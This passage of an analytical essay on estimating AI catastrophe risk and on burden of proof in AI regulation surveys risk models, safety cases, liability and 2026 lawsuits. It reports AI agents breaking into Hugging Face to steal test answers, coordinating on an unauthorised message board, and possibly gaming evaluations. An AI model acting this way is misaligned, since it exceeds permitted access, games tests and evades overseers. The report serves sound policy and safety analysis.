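When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all the steps, the overall estimate ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Someone who now considers the first step nearly certain, given how quickly AI has advanced, would raise his 5.1% estimate to 7.9% without changing any other step.

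The steps also help compare precautions. Suppose a six-month pause by the whole field would lower the fourth probability from 65% to 60%. The total would then fall by about 0.4 percentage points. If we treat disempowerment as being as bad as extinction, that is slightly more than the third of a point needed for the pause to break even by the earlier count of lives. The argument for a pause would then depend on whether it could make damage on that scale less likely, a narrower question than how likely doom is.

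### Too many steps, or too few routes

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can bias the total downwards. People are reluctant to give any step a probability of 99%, so each extra step tends to lower the answer. Ten steps at 90% give a total of 35%, whereas ten at 99% give 90%. People also find it hard to estimate a step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, we would have learned that they are hard to control and that people respond badly to warnings, so our estimate for the next step should rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

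Carlsmith tried to check for the bias by rewriting his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. He also replied that an argument with few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

The opposite worry is that the scenario leaves out other routes to the same outcome. A developer could deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore described the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for the missing routes. The figure also excludes disasters in which people use AI to seize power.

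Both problems suggest that 5% is too low on Carlsmith's own assumptions. But he also had more general doubts, which suggest it is too high. Very specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### When the inputs are uncertain

Bates, a health economist, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that multiplying single best guesses is misleading, because nobody knows the probability of each step precisely. He asked 42 people for six probabilities much like Carlsmith's, but on the assumption that someone invents artificial general intelligence. The product of their average answers was 18.7%. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%, as we would expect if multiplying steps lowers the answer a little.

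Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each, he picked one person's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. About half gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean, an average that very small values pull down strongly, was 1.6%.

The results bunch at the low end because a single low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that figure.

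Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. However, the simple average of his simulations was around 15%, and this is the relevant figure for a developer that has to decide now. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29%. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then 15%, although the geometric mean is only about 5%. A developer that used the geometric mean would ignore much of the danger in the worse case.

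The result is more useful for deciding what to investigate. In the simulations, one of the questions whose answers best distinguished low-risk worlds from high-risk ones was whether a misbehaving system could go on to disempower humanity. A delay would therefore be especially valuable if it let researchers find out how well people can contain such a system.

The method has two weaknesses. Bates admits that it fails if the steps are linked, because it picks each answer separately. The spread of opinion among 42 people may also be a poor guide to how high or low the real risk could be, since they could all be wrong in the same direction.

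### Fault trees

Engineers have more developed ways to combine steps. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the 1975 reactor study that first tried to standardise expert elicitation was also the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Carlsmith's argument is like a single path through such a tree. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. It uses "and" to join causes that must occur together and "or" to join causes that are each sufficient, so it can include several routes to the same disaster.

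Suppose a developer wants to know how likely one of its agents is to do serious damage outside the company in the next year. The agent might try because of a goal it acquired in training, or because a malicious user told it to. If the probabilities of these are 2% and 3%, the chance of at least one is about 4.9%. For the damage to happen, monitoring must also miss the attempt (20%) and staff must fail to stop the agent in time (10%). Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.1%.

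This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. But if monitoring misses the attempt because the agent hid it, staff will probably react too late too. Raising the last probability from 10% to 50% makes the total five times higher. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because a system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling the links is laborious because even five inputs have ten pairs that could be related, and ten inputs have 45.

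Together, these methods are called probabilistic risk assessment. They work well for reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor could fail. General-purpose AI is harder to assess because it can do many things and its mistakes can look like correct answers. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues adapted the approach to AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, including Wisakanto, assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what could go wrong if the system is competent and if it is incompetent. They trace routes forward from the system to possible harms and backward from the harms to the system. They then place each risk in a band instead of giving an exact probability, and record their assumptions.

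This makes it less likely that assessors will overlook a route, but they still need evidence from experiments, past incidents or expert judgment to choose a band. Benchmarks are better at showing whether a model has an ability than how often someone would use it to cause harm. Incident databases often don't record what part AI played, and estimates of the damage vary widely. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they also struggle without data to start from.

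The evidence is best for cyberattacks. In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues developed a method that starts with historical data on how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then estimate how far a model with a given benchmark score would raise each figure. No comparable data exist for loss of control. Even for cyberattacks, the baseline is getting harder to establish because attackers now use AI in ways that investigators may not notice.

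### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

A fault tree cannot include a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of these disasters. An agency writes a detailed account of an imagined AI catastrophe, including the points where someone could have prevented it. It sends the account to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the result, and starts another account.

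An event that underwriters expect once in 200 years, at a cost of $400 billion, adds $2 billion a year to expected losses. An analyst who looks only at past events would miss that entire amount.

The storytellers and underwriters need to be independent because a storyteller who makes a disaster vivid and believable may come to think it more likely than it is. Underwriters who had no part in the story can more easily conclude that it would almost never happen. Carpenter and colleagues therefore think the process could calm exaggerated fears as well as uncover neglected dangers. But their mathematical model assumes this independence, and they have not tested whether a frightening story would sway real underwriters.

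The method draws on a US government programme that asks insurers what an imaginary terrorist attack would cost them. The programme is a weaker precedent than it seems because it mainly asks for losses, and for AI the probability is harder to estimate. The model also assumes that underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. If they all underestimate the losses from a new kind of disaster, adding more scenarios will not correct the mistake.

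A misaligned AI system might also read the published stories and choose a plan that nobody had prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private. They warn regulators against adopting the strictest possible response just because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends. This warning resembles Hansson's objection to mere possibility arguments, but their remedy is to ask someone else for a probability.

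### What a risk model can support

The workshop participants did not agree on the best structure for a risk model or how detailed it should be. More detail can make a model more realistic, but it requires more inputs that nobody knows well. Most models describe one attack against fixed defences, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

The most serious open problem is how to check the results. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes. Researchers can instead test parts of a model, for example by measuring in a trial how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They can also check whether the conclusions change when the inputs do. A model that passes these checks could still be wrong about the full sequence of events leading to a catastrophe.

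Some participants wanted to use AI systems as simulated experts because human experts are scarce and expensive. Early results are promising, but this approach would rely on AI to estimate the danger of AI. A more capable system might also recognise the exercise and answer strategically.

How good a model has to be depends on the decision. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ by a factor of ten, even though in both, limiting agents' permissions prevents more damage than filtering their outputs. A developer could reasonably act on that ranking, but could not use the same models to show that a system is safe to release, particularly if they cover only some of the possible disasters. Jackson and colleagues think many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, which can be high enough to justify a precaution but can't show that one is unnecessary.

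### Why estimates do not yet decide

Other industries base decisions on risk estimates. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI companies should adopt similar limits, called risk thresholds, which set how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Most AI companies that set thresholds have instead used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards.

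A risk threshold has the advantage of addressing harm directly. A company can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and setting it in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the company found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to depend on, and a company that wanted to release a model would have an incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk estimate could inform a release decision but should not settle it. They expected estimates to play a larger part if reliability improved.

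If the risk limit were 1%, development could proceed under Carlsmith's low inputs but not under his high ones, and there is no agreed method for choosing between them.

By September 2026 the methods had improved, especially for cyberattacks, but this objection still held. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on how best to model AI risk, although the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods. They also found that most existing thresholds were still qualitative or based on capabilities.

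The problem is worse for loss of control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves itself could suddenly become much more powerful.

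Cotra, who works at the model evaluation organisation METR, thinks the recent enthusiasm for having outsiders verify companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to verify. Companies and independent investigators first need to publish much more evidence about the risk and about what companies are doing to manage it. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could help set safety standards. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge whether the investigators are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

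This seems right as a first step, but it has limits. METR published a description of its methods for one major investigation but not its prompts or code. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop wanted to restrict detailed scenarios to trusted bodies, because the scenarios could help attackers. Even with more evidence about individual steps, people would still have to judge how the steps combine.

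### What the 2026 incidents add

The investigation concerned a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", primarily a highly capable model that the company used only internally. The agents broke in to steal the answers to a test of hacking skills, according to The Decoder. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

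The Decoder also reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more in September, and also covers a new internal process for reporting safety problems. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".

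Some agents have broken into an outside company's systems to finish a task and worked together in ways their developer did not intend, so critics no longer have to argue that such behaviours are possible. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the behaviours have moved from plausible extrapolations to observed mechanisms. This strengthens the case for restricting agents' access and monitoring how they communicate.

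The effect on the probability of a catastrophe is smaller and much less certain. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's original figures and thinks the incidents were twice as likely if his third step is true as if it is false. Their probability for that step should rise from 40% to about 57%, and the total from 5.1% to about 7.3%. But the factor of two is a guess. Carlsmith gave the fourth step only 65% partly because he hoped people would respond to early warnings. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their training to improve safety, which is a reason to lower that figure slightly.

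We also can't work out how often agents behave this way from the number of incidents alone, because we would need to know how many tasks they attempted and how many incidents nobody noticed. It is unclear what drove the behaviour. An agent that steals test answers may care only about passing the test, and might have no use for power once it has passed. The incidents also don't show whether people could contain a system that did want power.

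## Who has to prove what in regulation

The incidents of 2026 made some steps toward a catastrophe more credible without showing how likely the whole sequence is. When the evidence runs out like this, somebody still has to lose the argument, and the burden of proof determines who. It has four parts:

- who must produce evidence first
- who must persuade the decision-maker in the end
- how convincing the evidence has to be
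- what happens if nobody is convincing enough

In an ordinary civil case in California, the plaintiff has to produce the evidence and persuade the judge or jury. The usual standard, under section 115 of the state's Evidence Code, is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means the claim must be more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the plaintiff loses and the defendant carries on as before.

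When nobody can give a probability, the burden of proof often decides the case. Suppose the most anyone can establish is that a model has between a 0.1% and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A critic can't prove that a disaster is more likely than not, and the developer can't prove that the chance is below 1%. Whichever of them has the burden of proof will lose, and we know this before either has presented any evidence. Regulators of medicines, chemicals and nuclear reactors have all had to choose who should bear that burden.

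### New medicines

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped it. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data poor but had no proof that the drug was dangerous. She kept it off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and by common estimates it harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

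In 1962, Congress reversed the default for new drugs. A company must now wait for the FDA's approval and supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The FDA must refuse approval if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe for use", so it can refuse without evidence of harm.

This risks keeping out medicines that would have helped people. British doctors could prescribe propranolol, an important heart drug, from 1965, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973, or for high blood pressure until 1976. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since the law passed. The decline began before 1962, so the law probably explains only part of it, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei,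 Anthropic's chief executive, says a drug candidate still typically takes seven to eight years to get through the process, partly because regulators assume that drugs often fail or turn out to be unsafe.

Drug companies can meet this burden of proof by running trials. A trial measures how often a drug helps and harms people, though it doesn't prove that the drug will never hurt anyone. AI developers have no equivalent trial for loss of control. If they had to prove to a similar standard that it won't happen, they might never be able to release a powerful model.

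### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the government. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, but didn't have to test it first. If the agency did nothing, the company could go ahead. The EPA often needed evidence of risk before it could order tests, because it generally had to find that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was reaching people or the environment in large amounts.

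Requiring the regulator to prove harm can leave harmful chemicals on sale, and it has left the EPA with little information about many chemicals. About 62,000 were on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of them. Even strong evidence of harm could be insufficient. The EPA spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to deal with the risk.

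Congress reformed the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone can make it. If the agency has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical. For chemicals already in use, the agency can now order tests more easily but still has to show an unreasonable risk before it can restrict them. The change has caused delays, and EPA officials estimated that from 2017 to 2022 the agency finished fewer than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days.

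The European Union went further in 2006 with its chemicals regulation, REACH. Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year have to register it with information about its hazards, and by 2018 they had registered more than 20,000 substances. The European Commission estimated that registration had cost over €2 billion by then. Officials checking the files have often found data missing.

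But REACH mostly moves the burden of *producing* evidence. To restrict a registered substance, the authorities usually have to show that its risk is unacceptable. The exceptions are the most worrying substances, which the EU places on a special list. For these, a company has to persuade officials to let it continue. European regulators therefore know much more about their chemicals than US regulators did under the 1976 law, even though the EU has not made every company prove that its products are safe.

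### Nuclear reactors

Under the long-standing rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States has the burden of proof. To get a licence, it must produce evidence and persuade the NRC that there is "reasonable assurance" the reactor will not endanger the public. A federal appeals court confirmed in 1987 that this standard does not require zero risk.

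Requiring developers to prove that their reactors are safe can delay safe reactors while dirtier power stations keep running. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first application for design approval. Any careful designer would have needed to do much of that work anyway, so we can't attribute all of it to the burden of proof. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certified the design in January 2023, about six years after the company applied. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months.

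| | Who produces evidence | Who must persuade | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines since 1962 | The maker | The maker | The drug stays off the market |
| New US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Mostly the EPA | The EPA | The company can sell the chemical |
| New US chemicals since 2016 | The maker, if the EPA asks | The EPA must decide either way | The EPA restricts the chemical |
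| Most chemicals under REACH | The maker or importer | The authorities | The chemical stays on sale |
| US nuclear reactors | The applicant | The applicant | The reactor doesn't operate |

### Safety cases

Some regulators require companies to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules made companies think hard enough about risk. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise.

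Buhl and colleagues sketch what a case for a frontier AI model might contain:

- **Objective:** the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- **Argument:** the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries, because it stays below a series of specified limits on dangerous abilities.
- **Evidence:** test results, expert advice on where the limits should be, reports from outside testers, and forecasts of how far people could improve the model after its release.
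- **Scope:** a particular model with particular safeguards, available online to anyone with a free account. The case allows for a year of better prompts and tools, and the developer has to write a new one if improvements go beyond that.

The objective is only an illustration, and it would be extremely difficult to meet. Suppose the developer's safety argument has a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, the possibility of a flaw adds one in 100,000 to the annual risk, which is 100 times the target of one in 10 million. The developer would need a looser target or several independent arguments.

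The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous will also stop working as models improve. Developers could then argue that their safeguards are good enough, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to show either of these reliably for much more dangerous systems.

Critics say safety cases in other industries give a false sense of assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work. Their clearest advantage for AI is that a reviewer who rejects the conclusion can point to the claim they don't believe.

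### A burden in two stages

Splitting the burden of proof means that a critic doesn't have to write a safety case for a model they have never examined, and a developer doesn't have to answer every disaster that somebody might imagine. The critic first has to show a credible route to harm. The developer then has to show that the route fails for the specific system, either because the model lacks a necessary ability or because something would reliably stop it. The critic never has to give a probability, and a regulator can use Hansson's tests to dismiss claims that would apply to any technology.

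NRC hearings have worked in much this way. Someone who opposes a licence must identify a specific problem, support it with facts or expert opinion, and show that there is a genuine dispute with the applicant. The applicant then has to prove its case on that point.

For example, a critic could cite the attack on Hugging Face to argue that a new agent might break into another company's systems to finish a task. That should be enough for the first stage. Saying that the agent behaved well in tests would be a weak answer from the developer. A better answer would be that the agent runs on machines with no outside connection, and that independent testers tried to get out and failed. This answer would no longer work if the developer wanted to release the model's weights, because the developer could not control which machines other people used.

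The split works only if critics can get enough evidence to pass the first stage. Developers have most of the relevant evidence, and if critics needed internal test results to make their case, they would usually lose by default. But a very low bar would let critics overwhelm a developer with claims. The regulator also has to decide what to do if the developer's answer is inconclusive. Requiring stronger safeguards seems reasonable for a model with limited access, but refusing permission makes more sense for a release that nobody could reverse.

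### Liability waits for harm

Under liability, a developer can go ahead without persuading anyone first, but it may have to pay if it causes harm. This avoids arguments about what might happen, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to be careful. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that following common practice is not a complete defence in the United States. In a 1932 case about cargo lost at sea, a court held a tugboat's owner to blame for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

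The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later turned the idea into a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than *PL*, where *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. This is another break-even calculation. If a $10 million safeguard would prevent a $10 billion loss, leaving it out is careless whenever the probability is above 0.1%, so a court may not need an exact probability.

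Plausibility arguments matter here because a developer that has received a credible warning can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. California sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI may dispute that, but the court at least has an event to examine.

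Liability is much less useful against a catastrophe. After human extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate, and even a smaller disaster could cost more than the developer owns. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm, well above its cost. But a company with $1 trillion in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would reduce the company's expected loss by only $1 billion, and the company has a financial reason to leave it out.

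Insurance fills only part of this gap. Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which guarantees some compensation but does not make accidents smaller. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. They would then pay while they still can, but courts would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been.

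### What AI law demands

The AI laws in force in December 2026 mainly require developers to produce evidence. Few make them persuade anyone before they release a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models that has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. It also has to send California summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation, including for breaking its own framework, but nobody has to approve a model before its release.

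New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed on amendments that dropped this rule.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a two-stage burden. Under Article 51, officials presume that a model has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The presumption stands unless the developer rebuts it with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" under Article 52. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk once an evaluation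 raises "serious and substantiated concern", which is much easier to show than that a catastrophe is likely. It can also restrict or recall a model.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, puts more of the burden of persuasion on them. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. But the developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the test is weaker than the one a reactor's operator faces.

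Rules that apply at release can also miss dangers from models a company uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. After such incidents, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

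The United States has no comparable federal law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

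Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would also have to convince a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the rival FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require licences. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and on automated AI research.

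If evaluators found that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon but could not say how likely this was, Commerce would struggle to show an imminent risk, so the model would stay available. The 1976 chemicals law had the same default, though the possible damage here is much greater. Amodei had argued in June for rules modelled on aviation, under which the government would block models that "do not meet high standards of safety". Aircraft makers must show that their aircraft meet the standards, so the analogy suggests a heavier burden on developers than the draft imposed.

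Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Abuse is a serious concern, particularly for a company already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that a government facing irreversible harm must be able to block a model first and argue about it later. He points out that even workplace safety officials, whom Cimino gave as a comparison, can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer.

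A compromise could set a different burden of proof at each stage. The government could block a model for a few weeks based on an evaluator's credible warning, but would have to meet a higher standard to extend the block. A mistaken block would cost the developer a few weeks of revenue, while releasing a dangerous model might be irreversible if its weights were public.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies with employee-like access, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace of frontier development. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't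 protect a company from being sued. He thinks liability alone is not enough. He still opposes a general pause because he believes developers can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He would therefore require much more evidence from developers but let development continue by default.

### Suing to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to change that default by stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

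The nonprofits have the burden of proof in this case, and much of their evidence comes from the companies. They cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. These statements show that the companies took the danger seriously, but they are personal judgments. Even Amodei's 25% is well below the "more likely than not" that a plaintiff normally has to prove, so the nonprofits need to argue that exposing the public to the risk is itself unlawful. Recent events, such as agents getting into an Australian government health database, are stronger evidence, but they support an order requiring better containment more easily than an order to stop all development.

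Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The comparison is fair for medicines and reactors, but American chemical companies had something close to that freedom for 40 years.

Other plaintiffs want to shift the burden to the developer. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody could ensure this with current methods, so the eight states' condition would amount to a ban, whereas OpenAI could meet Florida's by accepting outside oversight. Developers may also face legal trouble for slowing down. AI users in Florida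 and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow their development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

### How much evidence a policy needs

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy want lawmakers to understand a risk before they restrict anything. Amodei explains this view in his June essay. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers, but nobody knew exactly what form they would take or how to test for them. Laws written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, and called for binding rules once it was clear that models could threaten cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor would also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

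In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence should guide policy but warn that a very high standard of evidence can favour inaction. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. The evidence about AI is also skewed, since developers control much of the information and some harms are far easier to measure than others. Casper and his colleagues recommend starting with rules that generate evidence, such as requirements that developers register models, document how they built them, report incidents and give outside researchers access.

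They are clearly right about disclosure rules like these. Requiring proof of danger before developers have to disclose anything would repeat the mistake of the 1976 chemicals law, and disclosure burdens developers far less than a halt. Their argument is much weaker as a justification for stopping development, and someone who wanted to ban a model would still need a reason to think it dangerous.

Amodei's approach of waiting for the risks to become clear worked fairly well for cyberattacks, because the early incidents were serious enough to notice but small enough to survive. But he worries that the policies now emerging are at least a year behind the technology, and we can't count on similar warning before a loss of control. Lawmakers could prepare by deciding now which test results would trigger stricter rules and what a developer must do if its tests are inconclusive.

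## What developers have done when they could not rule out a danger

Anthropic already had a rule for inconclusive tests when it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, in May 2025. If the company could not show that a model was well below a dangerous level of ability, it had to treat the model as having reached that level. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with stronger safeguards for this reason, and the company did not know whether the model needed them.

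### Claude Opus 4

The rule comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reached this threshold needed protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

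To keep a model on the weaker ASL-2 protections, Anthropic staff had to argue that the threshold was far enough away. They had to identify the most likely ways to misuse the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out those skills, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of tests. If the argument fell short, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a long period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

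Anthropic did not need a probability estimate to apply this rule, but it had evidence that the danger was more than a mere possibility. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for steps in making such weapons. Some outside testers found that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and kept the weaker protections. The threat was the same for both models, but Opus 4 seemed closer to the threshold.

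Anthropic was still testing Opus 4 when it released the model, because testing takes longer as models approach a threshold. To avoid delaying the release, it applied ASL-3 safeguards after concluding that the model did not need the stricter level above them. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before a model definitely required them, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

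### What the safeguards did and what they cost

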